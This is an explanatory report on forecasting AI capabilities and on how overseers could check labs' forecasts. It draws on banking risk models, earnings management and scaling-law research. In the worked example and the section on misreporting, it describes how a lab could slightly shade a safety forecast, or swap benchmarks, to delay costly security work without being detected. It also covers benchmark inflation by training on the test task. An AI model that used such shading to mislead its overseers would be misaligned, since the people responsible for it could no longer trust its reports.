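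The two main studies also disagree about where the bias is greatest. Behn and colleagues found it was greatest among the safest borrowers, and explained that a small cut in estimated risk saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found that a shortage of capital had a larger effect on estimates for risky borrowers, and explained that a bank has to cut those estimates more to save the same amount. Part of the difference may come from how the studies measured bias, but each pattern gives less support to an explanation based on the capital formula if the formula can explain both. The link between low capital and low reported risk is better supported, because both studies found it.

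Regulators have since given banks less discretion. According to Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB*, the committee concluded after the financial crisis that banks could not model some credit risks reliably or consistently enough to set capital. Reforms agreed in 2017 raised the minimum probability of default that a bank may report and limited how far its own models can reduce its total capital requirement.

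### Reported earnings in trade cases

Investors also use a company's earnings to value it, while trade authorities use them to decide whether imports have harmed it enough to justify protection. Managers have some influence over the figure because it includes accruals, which record income and costs that differ from the cash received and paid that year. One example is an allowance for bills that customers may never pay, which the company has to estimate.

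Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, separated the accruals that a company's circumstances would explain from those that probably reflected managers' choices. She found that managers chose accruals that lowered reported earnings during investigations by the US International Trade Commission. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* reports a similar drop during antitrust investigations, and no change in a matched group of uninvestigated companies.

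Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found that European companies lowered their reported earnings around the time they asked for tariffs on imports they said were unfairly cheap. They did so more when accounting data directly affected the size of the tariff, and less when they were also raising money from investors or lenders. This fits the theory of mutual discipline between two audiences, although investors and lenders only reduced the distortion and did not eliminate it.

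Welker described the preliminary results in QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. Companies had raised earnings by about 1% of assets in the years that the authorities used as a baseline and lowered them by about 1% in the years of alleged harm. When the authorities later reviewed whether existing tariffs were helping, companies had a reason to show improvement, and they raised their earnings.

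### ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

Investors and trade authorities see the same earnings, but ExxonMobil told investors about one set of carbon costs and used another for some of its internal planning. Oil companies estimate the future cost of emitting carbon because taxes and regulations may raise it. ExxonMobil's public figure, which it called a proxy cost, rose to $60 a tonne in wealthy countries by 2030. Until mid-2014, its internal guidance for planning projects used $40. New York's attorney general sued the company in October 2018, alleging that it had misled investors about how carefully it managed the risk of climate regulation.

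Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil in *People of the State of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* in December 2019. Under the Martin Act, the state's securities-fraud law, the attorney general had to prove that the company had made a misleading statement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor, but not that it had intended to deceive anyone. The judge found that she had not proved that ExxonMobil made such a statement.

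He accepted that the two figures had different purposes. ExxonMobil used the proxy cost to forecast world demand for energy and the other figure to estimate what a particular project's emissions would cost. He also thought that a reasonable investor would not have relied on speculative costs decades in the future, and he noted that the state had called no investor who claimed to have been misled. The ruling concerned securities law, and he said it did not excuse the company from responsibility for its emissions.

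A gap between a public figure and an internal one is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty unless both describe the same thing. A lab that gave investors a bold forecast about the economy and gave its overseer a modest one about its next model could defend itself as ExxonMobil did, perhaps correctly. An overseer would learn more by asking the finance and safety teams to forecast the same ability for the same date, or by requiring the lab to explain any difference in writing, as the use test does.

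### What carries over to AI labs

The banking studies depend on many loan outcomes. If a bank reports a default rate of 1.8% and the true rate is 2.6%, the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 1,100 loans, even if the defaults are independent. Behn and colleagues had 237,985 observations from loans whose estimates counted. A lab trains a few major models a year, and it is harder to tell whether one has crossed a threshold than whether a company has defaulted. Whether a model is judged able to help a novice build a biological weapon, for instance, depends on the test, the elicitation and what the testers count as real help.

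Bank supervisors face a milder form of this problem with loans to governments and other borrowers that rarely default. The Basel Committee suggests that banks pool their data, compare their estimates with outside ones and, where an estimate is too unreliable, use the upper end of its range. Labs could similarly share their forecasting records and prepare safeguards for the high end of the forecast. Several labs could also forecast results on the same public benchmark, allowing the kind of comparison Plosser and Santos made.

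Banks must also get a supervisor's approval before they use a model to set capital, and no comparable body approves the methods that labs use to forecast capabilities. The incentives also differ. A bank saves some capital with every small cut in an estimate, so the bias in Germany appeared at every level of risk. A lab has the most reason to lower an estimate that falls just above a threshold, so an average over all its forecasts could hide the bias.

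The effect of financial pressure seems more likely to carry over to AI labs. Banks that were short of capital reported the least risk, so an overseer might look hardest at labs that are short of money or falling behind a rival. A lab's use of forecasts in its business offers limited protection against misreporting, because a lab can also use one number internally and report another.

A company's prices and purchases can reveal beliefs that it hides in its reports, because acting on a false belief is expensive. A bank that sets its interest rates using a risk estimate it knows is too low will lose money. For labs, the nearest equivalents are compute commitments, long-term contracts, hiring plans and security spending. If a lab's safety forecast gives a low chance that AI will automate much of its research next year, but the lab cuts research hiring and reserves compute for AI agents to do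 the work, its budget is probably better evidence of what its leaders believe. The lab could disguise its plans once overseers started checking them, but it would lose far more by giving up compute it wants than by changing a number in a report.

A purchase is still harder to interpret than an interest rate, because a compute order depends on expected demand as well as on how capable the lab expects its models to be. A lab that fears a shortage may also order for an outcome it considers unlikely. Changes over time are easier to interpret. If new test results lead a lab to double its compute order while its safety forecast stays the same, an overseer can ask why the results changed only the order.

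## Observational scaling laws: predicting abilities from existing models

An overseer who doubts a lab's forecast can look at what the lab buys and can also make their own forecast from public data. One way is to use the observational scaling laws that Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*.

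An ordinary scaling law works only within one model family, a set of models of different sizes trained in the same way. Most families have too few members for a reliable curve; Meta's Llama-2 had three. Combining families gives more data, but some families turn compute into ability far more efficiently than others. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, scored 58% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's OPT-66B took about three times as much compute to train and scored 27%, barely better than guessing. Ruan and colleagues therefore predicted performance on hard tasks from a model's general abilities, and assumed that each family converts compute into those abilities at its own rate.

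### From benchmark scores to a forecast

Ruan and colleagues first collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight public benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, science questions, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. Most of the scores came from public leaderboards, and less than 1% were missing.

They then reduced the eight scores to three capability measures by principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, and then finds further sums that capture as much as possible of what is left. For each model m, the kth measure is

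S_k,m = γ_k,1 B_1,m + γ_k,2 B_2,m + … + γ_k,8 B_8,m

Here B_i,m is the model's score on benchmark i minus the average score on that benchmark, and γ_k,i is the weight of that benchmark in measure k. The first measure is a weighted average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, the third mainly programming, and the three together accounted for about 97%. The extra measures are useful because models with similar compute can have different strengths. StarCoderBase, which was trained on program code, solved 34% of the HumanEval programming problems, while Llama-2-7B solved 13%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, StarCoderBase scored 47% and Llama-2-7B scored 78%.

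Within each family, the measures rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S_k,m ≈ θ_k,f log C_m + ν_k,f

C_m is the model's training compute, θ_k,f is how much family f gains on measure k for each tenfold increase in compute, and ν_k,f sets the family's starting level. Ruan and colleagues estimated compute as six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token. Llama-2-7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. The straight line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family for the first measure, but it fit the other two less closely.

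Finally, a logistic curve links the three measures to accuracy on a harder task:

Y_m = σ(β_1 S_1,m + β_2 S_2,m + β_3 S_3,m + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Y_m is the model's accuracy, and the function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The constants β and α are the same for every family, so data from all 77 models can be used to estimate them. Another constant can raise the bottom of the curve for tasks where guessing gets some answers right, though it was unnecessary for most of the fits.

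Substituting the straight lines into the curve gives an ordinary scaling law for one family, Y = σ(w log C + b), where only w and b depend on the family. This lets Ruan and colleagues express any model's ability as the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match it. For unscrambling words, their fitted curve is σ(2.00 log C − 6.11), with C in units of 10²¹ operations. The curve gives 9% accuracy at the compute of Llama-2-7B and a little over 43% at ten times that compute.

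### The original tests

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of weaker models and used the curves to predict the scores of stronger ones. In most tests, they fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and held out the other 30.

Ruan and colleagues started with abilities that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that they seem to appear suddenly once models are large enough and so can't be predicted from smaller ones. The four main tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Earlier studies had plotted only a handful of models, which can make a steep curve look like a jump. With dozens of models, the curves were smooth. They could often predict where performance would take off by using only models that did slightly better than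 guessing. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. On a further task, transliterating words into a phonetic alphabet, the forecast missed the trend, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covered the skill.

Ruan and colleagues next tested predictions for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, for example by giving commands to a computer. They held out the top 10% of models on two agent benchmarks, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate but covered very few models. When the team held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low, which is the more dangerous direction for safety planning. The fitted curves gave a lot of weight to programming scores. If agent performance really depends on programming ability, a lab that improves its coding product will also make its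 models better at acting on their own.

Observational scaling laws also predict how much models gain from better prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting shows a model worked examples so that it reasons step by step, and self-consistency combines the answers from several such attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fitted curves give a model with Llama-2-7B's compute about 6% accuracy with plain prompting and 17% with chain-of-thought. At ten times the compute, they give 17% and 61%. The gain from chain-of-thought grows from about 10 percentage points to 44. Safety staff who measured the gain on a small model and assumed it would stay the same would badly underestimate what a large model could do with better prompting.

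Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B, which was far larger than any model used in the fits. The equations again did better than predictions based on compute. Forecasts for plain prompting on GSM8K were slightly off but followed the general trend.

To predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, so they could make the prediction only after GPT-4 had been trained. They later revised the paper to emphasise that its predictions start from benchmark scores and not from compute. A lab planning next year's model has to predict those scores too, and any error in those predictions carries over to the harder task. The tests better support a more modest use, in which a lab runs cheap benchmarks on a new model to decide whether it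 needs an expensive safety test.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab wants to forecast how well its next model will find security flaws in software. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that one capability measure S is enough and that the fitted curve is

accuracy = σ(1.5S − 3)

When S is 1, the accuracy is σ(−1.5), or about 18%. When S is 2 it is 50%, and when S is 3 it is about 82%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to S, one increase takes a model from 18% to 50%, and another takes it to 82%.

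The lab's safety policy requires stronger safeguards if the model finds at least 50% of the flaws, because it would then help attackers. The product team wants to sell the model to companies for fixing their own software, but those companies will pay for it only if it finds at least 80%. The table shows what happens if the forecast of S is wrong by 0.3 in either direction.

| Forecast S | Forecast accuracy | Accuracy if S is off by 0.3 | Safeguards required (50%)? | Product ready (80%)? |
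|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 12% to 26% | No | No |
| 2 | 50% | 39% to 61% | Uncertain | No |
| 3 | 82% | 74% to 88% | Yes | Uncertain |

At S = 2, the error affects whether the policy requires safeguards, but it makes no difference to the product team because even 61% is too low for a product. At S = 3, the model needs safeguards despite the error, but the product team can't tell whether the model is good enough to sell.

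An error of 0.3 in S is equivalent to being wrong about compute by a factor of two, because 10^0.3 is about 2. The curve reaches 80% when S is 2.92. To reach 80% even if S turns out 0.3 lower than forecast, the product team has to plan for 3.22, which takes twice the compute. To have safeguards ready even if S turns out 0.3 higher than forecast, the safety team has to prepare for any model with a forecast S above 1.7. At 1.7, the forecast accuracy is only 39%.

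The example also shows that a lab could delay security work by shading its forecast only slightly. Suppose the errors in S are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the lab begins expensive security work once the chance of crossing the threshold reaches 20%. A forecast of S = 1.75 gives a 20% chance, and a forecast of 1.70 gives 16%. The 0.05 difference corresponds to about 12% more compute. A forecaster might be able to move S that far just by replacing one of the benchmarks, and could probably give a defensible technical reason for the change.

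### Why the method suits both uses

Finance and safety staff can both use the method because it doesn't require training new models. Testing 77 models still takes some work, but Ruan and colleagues found that 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves for prompting gains as the full set of 47. Randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with more models. A team that creates a new benchmark can therefore run it on about a dozen public models and estimate how stronger ones will do.

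The method also works across companies. A product team can use the scores a rival published at launch to estimate how the rival's new model will perform on a task that matters to the team's customers. It can also compare how much compute different training recipes need to reach the same ability, which affects how much compute to buy. Safety staff can use the same curves to see whether other companies' models are approaching a dangerous level, and to estimate how much a model's abilities might improve with better prompting.

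Outsiders can also use this method, so they can check a lab's forecast. If a lab reports that its new model is unlikely to do well on a certain task, a regulator with the model's ordinary benchmark scores can fit a curve and compare the result with the lab's forecast. Before the model exists, though, the regulator would need to know how much compute the lab plans to use and how efficiently the lab turns compute into ability. Developers of closed models seldom publish this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute data is much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. The lab can therefore forecast a model it is still planning, while outsiders mostly have to wait for its release.

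### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts models on a single scale even if they have taken different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, adapted it from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

expected score = σ(a_b (G_m − D_b))

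G_m is the general capability of model m (its ECI), and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope a_b measures how quickly scores change around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

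A computer estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best explain the observed scores. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B makes it possible to compare A with C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) described the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. Ruan and colleagues needed an almost complete table. ECI can cover many more years of progress because it tolerates the gaps that arise when people don't run old, easy tests on new models or new, hard tests on old ones.

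According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current version uses 41 benchmarks and gives each model a range of plausible values as well as an average. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

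Unlike the observational method, ECI by itself only describes existing models. It uses no information about compute, model families or release dates, and it gives each model one number where Ruan and colleagues gave three. Forecasting a benchmark score requires extending the ECI trend over time, or fitting a separate relationship between ECI and compute, and then using the benchmark's curve to convert the predicted ECI into a score. Ho and colleagues did both, and also converted capability into METR's task lengths, a measure that both investors and safety staff follow. Google DeepMind funded their work, and members of its safety and alignment team helped write it.

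A single scale works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks. But a single scale leaves out more of the variation in the ECI data than in Ruan and colleagues' data, which covered older models and benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of the ECI data captured about half of the variation, compared with nearly 80% in the older data. A second component, which was only borderline significant, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were better at agent tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

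The same analysis considers two explanations for the large first component. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal for safety forecasts. If there is one deep ability, a general score should help predict dangerous skills that nobody tried to teach. If the abilities are separate, those skills may lag behind the general score until someone trains for them, and then rise quickly. The distinctive profile of the Claude models is weak evidence for separate abilities.

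ECI points are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the scale to anything outside them, such as how long a task takes a person. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ and argues that the modelling assumptions determine how far apart the scores are. The order of the models seems more robust. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from agent benchmarks, used a simpler formula and no new tests to rank 74 models, and its ranking broadly agreed with Epoch AI's. So an outsider can check whether one model is ahead of another, but a safety threshold at a particular ECI score would need a separate argument for why that score is dangerous.

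### Where the forecasts can fail

Public benchmarks are easy to collect but also easy to train for. Contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, lets a model memorise answers. Labs can also improve scores legitimately, by training on the kind of task a benchmark contains. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) showed that this practice distorts comparisons between models. Newer models seemed to get higher MMLU scores from the same compute, but old and new models followed the same scaling law after an adjustment for this training.

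Such training raises the measured S without an equal rise in ability on other tasks, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate that ability. In the worked example, inflating S from 2 to 2.3 would raise the forecast from 50% to 61% while the model's real performance stayed at 50%. Epoch AI warns that developers may also publish only their most flattering results, and reduces the problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition.

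Differences between model families make it harder to forecast capability from compute. Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability rises with compute in three generations of Meta's Llama models. On their original scale, where GPT-5 was 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.41 units for the first generation, 0.46 for Llama 2 and only 0.28 for Llama 3.1. They had doubts about the last figure but no strong reason to exclude it. A lab that changes its training data or methods may not know how much its next family will gain from added compute until it has trained several members, and even within a family the relationship may not be a straight line. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) includes family differences in its statistical model, but nobody can estimate them for a family that doesn't exist yet.

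The capability measures may also mean less than their names suggest. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first component mostly stands for model size, and that principal component analysis treats random errors in the scores as real differences in ability. The measures then overfit the chosen benchmarks and work less well on new tasks. In Kearns's alternative, size influences a few underlying abilities, which produce the scores with some error. This approach predicted unfamiliar tasks more accurately. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* points out that many models on a leaderboard are versions of the same base model, so two abilities can appear to be linked merely because both came from that base. A forecaster who counts these versions as independent evidence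 will also be too confident.

Heavy later training is a bigger problem now than when Ruan and colleagues did their study. They tested mostly base models and didn't study models that use a lot of extra compute to answer each question. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A forecast that assumed the older relationship between pretraining compute and ability would have been too low, and safety plans that relied on it would have underestimated what models could do.

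*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates what a developer could achieve with good post-training at each amount of pretraining compute, by fitting the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores. Base models were already close to this level on knowledge tests but far below it on hard mathematics and instruction following. The 98th percentile is more useful for safety planning than the average because it is closer to the most that someone could get out of a model. It is still an estimate for the methods of its time, and the level for mathematics kept rising as methods improved.

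The most serious gap concerns dangerous abilities. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still have a low ECI. The benchmarks behind the general index include almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 of them to make a separate Cyber ECI, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose ability to find software vulnerabilities caused so much alarm, has a Cyber ECI but no general one, so outsiders had no general score from which to predict what it would do.

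Forecasting whether a model can help make biological weapons is harder still, because a detailed public test of that ability might help an attacker. Labs can keep such tests private and run them on their own models and on open ones, but then outsiders can't reproduce the forecast. Even the labs will have little data if no model has yet succeeded. Ruan and colleagues found that their ranges of uncertainty could be wider when few models did better than guessing, and Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for the same reason. Forecasts that rely on those estimates will tend to predict success later than it happens. Product teams have an easier task because coding and mathematics have many public benchmarks, and models already do well enough on many of them for forecasters to fit a curve.

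## Statistical tests: how accurate capability forecasts have been

A curve can fit existing models closely and still predict the next one badly. A fairer, out-of-sample test is to fit the curve to some models and check how well it predicts others, usually larger or newer ones. The result depends heavily on what is being forecast and how far ahead.

### Forecasts from compute

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used a forecast to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. Meta had a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which it could use for a larger model or for more training text. Its researchers trained small models with budgets of up to 10²² operations and found which size gave the lowest loss at each budget. Extending the trend 3,800-fold gave a best size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion. The forecast didn't have to be exact,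 because the curves of loss against size became flatter as budgets grew, so a slightly larger or smaller model would have done about as well.

Meta also forecast the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, in two steps. It first related compute to the probability that its small models gave to the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that probability to accuracy, using both the small models and the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. The forecast was only slightly too low. The Llama 2 scores probably helped by showing how accuracy changes at a level the small models had not reached.

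In a two-step forecast, any error in the first step carries over into the second. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested a direct formula instead:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This formula is close to OpenAI's for GPT-4's programming score, but takes the logarithm of the overall score, so it still works when small models never solve a particular problem.

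The team fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average miss was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. On ARC Challenge, one two-step version fitted the smaller models better than a rival direct formula did but predicted the larger models worse, so a close fit is poor evidence that a forecast will be right.

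These errors are small, but the forecasts did not extrapolate far. Meta had to extrapolate over 500 times further. The Apple models also shared one training recipe and had no post-training. When the team trained other models only on general web text, the models' scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so a formula fitted to one mix of data may be useless for another. The team also left out scores less than 5 points above guessing because they were too noisy, so the formula, like the GPT-4 method, is weak at predicting abilities that models are only beginning to show.

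### Why many tasks resist forecasting

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed predictable improvement in scores as pretraining loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

They also looked at ten tasks that two research teams had both tested, using some of the same training data. On three of them, the teams' results followed different patterns. On CommonsenseQA, a common-sense question set, one team's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean scaling law. The teams had used different model designs and numbers of answer choices, which few people would expect to matter so much.

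Lourie and colleagues tested whether there was a trend that could be extrapolated. They didn't check forecasts against later results, so their 39% isn't directly comparable with the Apple errors, and both studies can be right. A lab that controls its own data and methods, and picks benchmarks whose scores follow a steady trend, can probably forecast its next model's scores a short way ahead. But a safety team has to test for the dangers it is concerned about, even when those scores are hard to forecast.

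Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives 2% of its probability to the right answer and 1% to the most tempting wrong one, with the rest spread over words that aren't among the choices. A larger model gives 4% to the right answer and 5% to the wrong one. Its probability for the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but it now chooses the wrong answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found this mechanism in five model families and twelve benchmarks.

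One study measured how closely the score on each question correlated with compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when the score was the right answer's probability relative to the other available choices, and it fell again when answers were marked simply right or wrong. Giving credit for partial confidence, as the Brier score does, did not restore the correlation. To predict scores that depend on the available choices, a forecaster would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

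Yet Meta predicted performance on ARC Challenge well. The results probably differ because Schaeffer and colleagues studied individual questions, and unpredictable changes on individual questions largely cancel out in the overall score. A forecast of the overall score is good enough for a product team that wants to know whether the next model will be better at science. But a safety team may care about a few specific steps in making a weapon, where averaging won't help. The multiple-choice mechanism also can't explain failed forecasts on coding or agent tasks, which have no list of answers to choose from.

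### Limits that hold and limits that move

Forecasts can also go wrong because methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tested this for its estimates of the best scores that post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute. It divided models by release date into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the 98th percentile of scores in one period, and counted how many models beat it in the next, about three months later. If nothing had changed, 2% should have beaten it.

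On four of six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and general reasoning, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of that target. On hard mathematics, and to a lesser extent on following instructions, too many new models beat the old limit in the earliest test. The researchers also estimated the limit for models with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of a dataset that ran to March 2026. The limit rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

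An error of 2 percentage points can mean that twice as many models beat a limit as forecast, 4% instead of 2%. The test also compared models only within the range of compute already seen, while a lab planning a much larger model has to extrapolate in compute as well as in time. The researchers sensibly suggest refitting the curve when too many new models beat it, but this corrects the forecast only after those models have been built.

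### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Agent tasks are closer to what both customers and attackers want. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best methods started from a model's release date, which reflects better ways of building models as well as more compute. Using the date to predict a general capability measure, and that measure to predict a benchmark score, gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Replacing the capability measure with Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, gave an error of 9.5 points. Predicting scores directly from compute gave 11.9.

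The team used dates and Elo ratings to forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026. An AI Digest survey had already asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to make forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
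| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | no forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | no forecast | 40.7% |

The human forecasters did at least as well as the statistical trend on RE-Bench and slightly worse on the other two shared benchmarks. The RE-Bench comparison is a little unfair, because Pimpale and colleagues had no scores from heavily optimised agents and the outcome covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their method did not account for the extra compute that reasoning models use and might be too conservative.

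Both forecasts were too high for software repair, which labs compete to sell, and far too low for cybersecurity. Epoch AI suggests that many survey respondents expected labs to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, which would attract scrutiny, and lowered their forecasts too much as a result.

The choice of setup made a bigger difference than any of these forecast errors. Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the software problems with simple tools, while the best public setup for the same model solved 62%. A product team can forecast scores for its own setup, but a safety team has to allow for the best setup anyone else might build.

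Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and each outcome depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on its models. The largest error was on weapons, where many forecasters had doubted that models could give real help to people without expertise.

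Revenue was harder to forecast than most of the benchmarks. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the gap, because the correct figure and threefold growth, the top of many forecasters' range, would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. A finance team that correctly forecasts next year's benchmark scores can therefore still underestimate revenue and order far too little compute.

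### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, published new forecasts in January 2026. One was for the longest software task that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too low.

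However, that estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is close to the previous model's level, and the upper bound is far above her 80th percentile. METR's tests contained too few long tasks to narrow this range, so even a perfect forecast would have been hard to confirm.

Cotra had also chosen an easier and a harder milestone in each of five fields, giving AI an 80% chance of reaching the easier one by the end of 2026 and a 20% chance of reaching the harder one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an early assessment published in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, reported that models had already finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They were still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead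 and logistics roughly on schedule. Her sample may exaggerate the general pace because she picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Other forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. The writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared groups over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters predicted some of the slowest progress, while experts did better. Company leaders were the main group to expect progress too soon, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to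 take between six and 18 months.

This fits the theory of shading, since leaders who are raising money have a reason to forecast high, but optimism alone would produce the same pattern. In either case, an overseer who had discounted the leaders' forecasts as hype and trusted the superforecasters would have prepared too late.

### Revenue as an input to a risk forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will automate coding, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The group used to rely on METR's task lengths, but nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster cut his estimate of that length from three years to one after seeing a single new model.

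Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods in August. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

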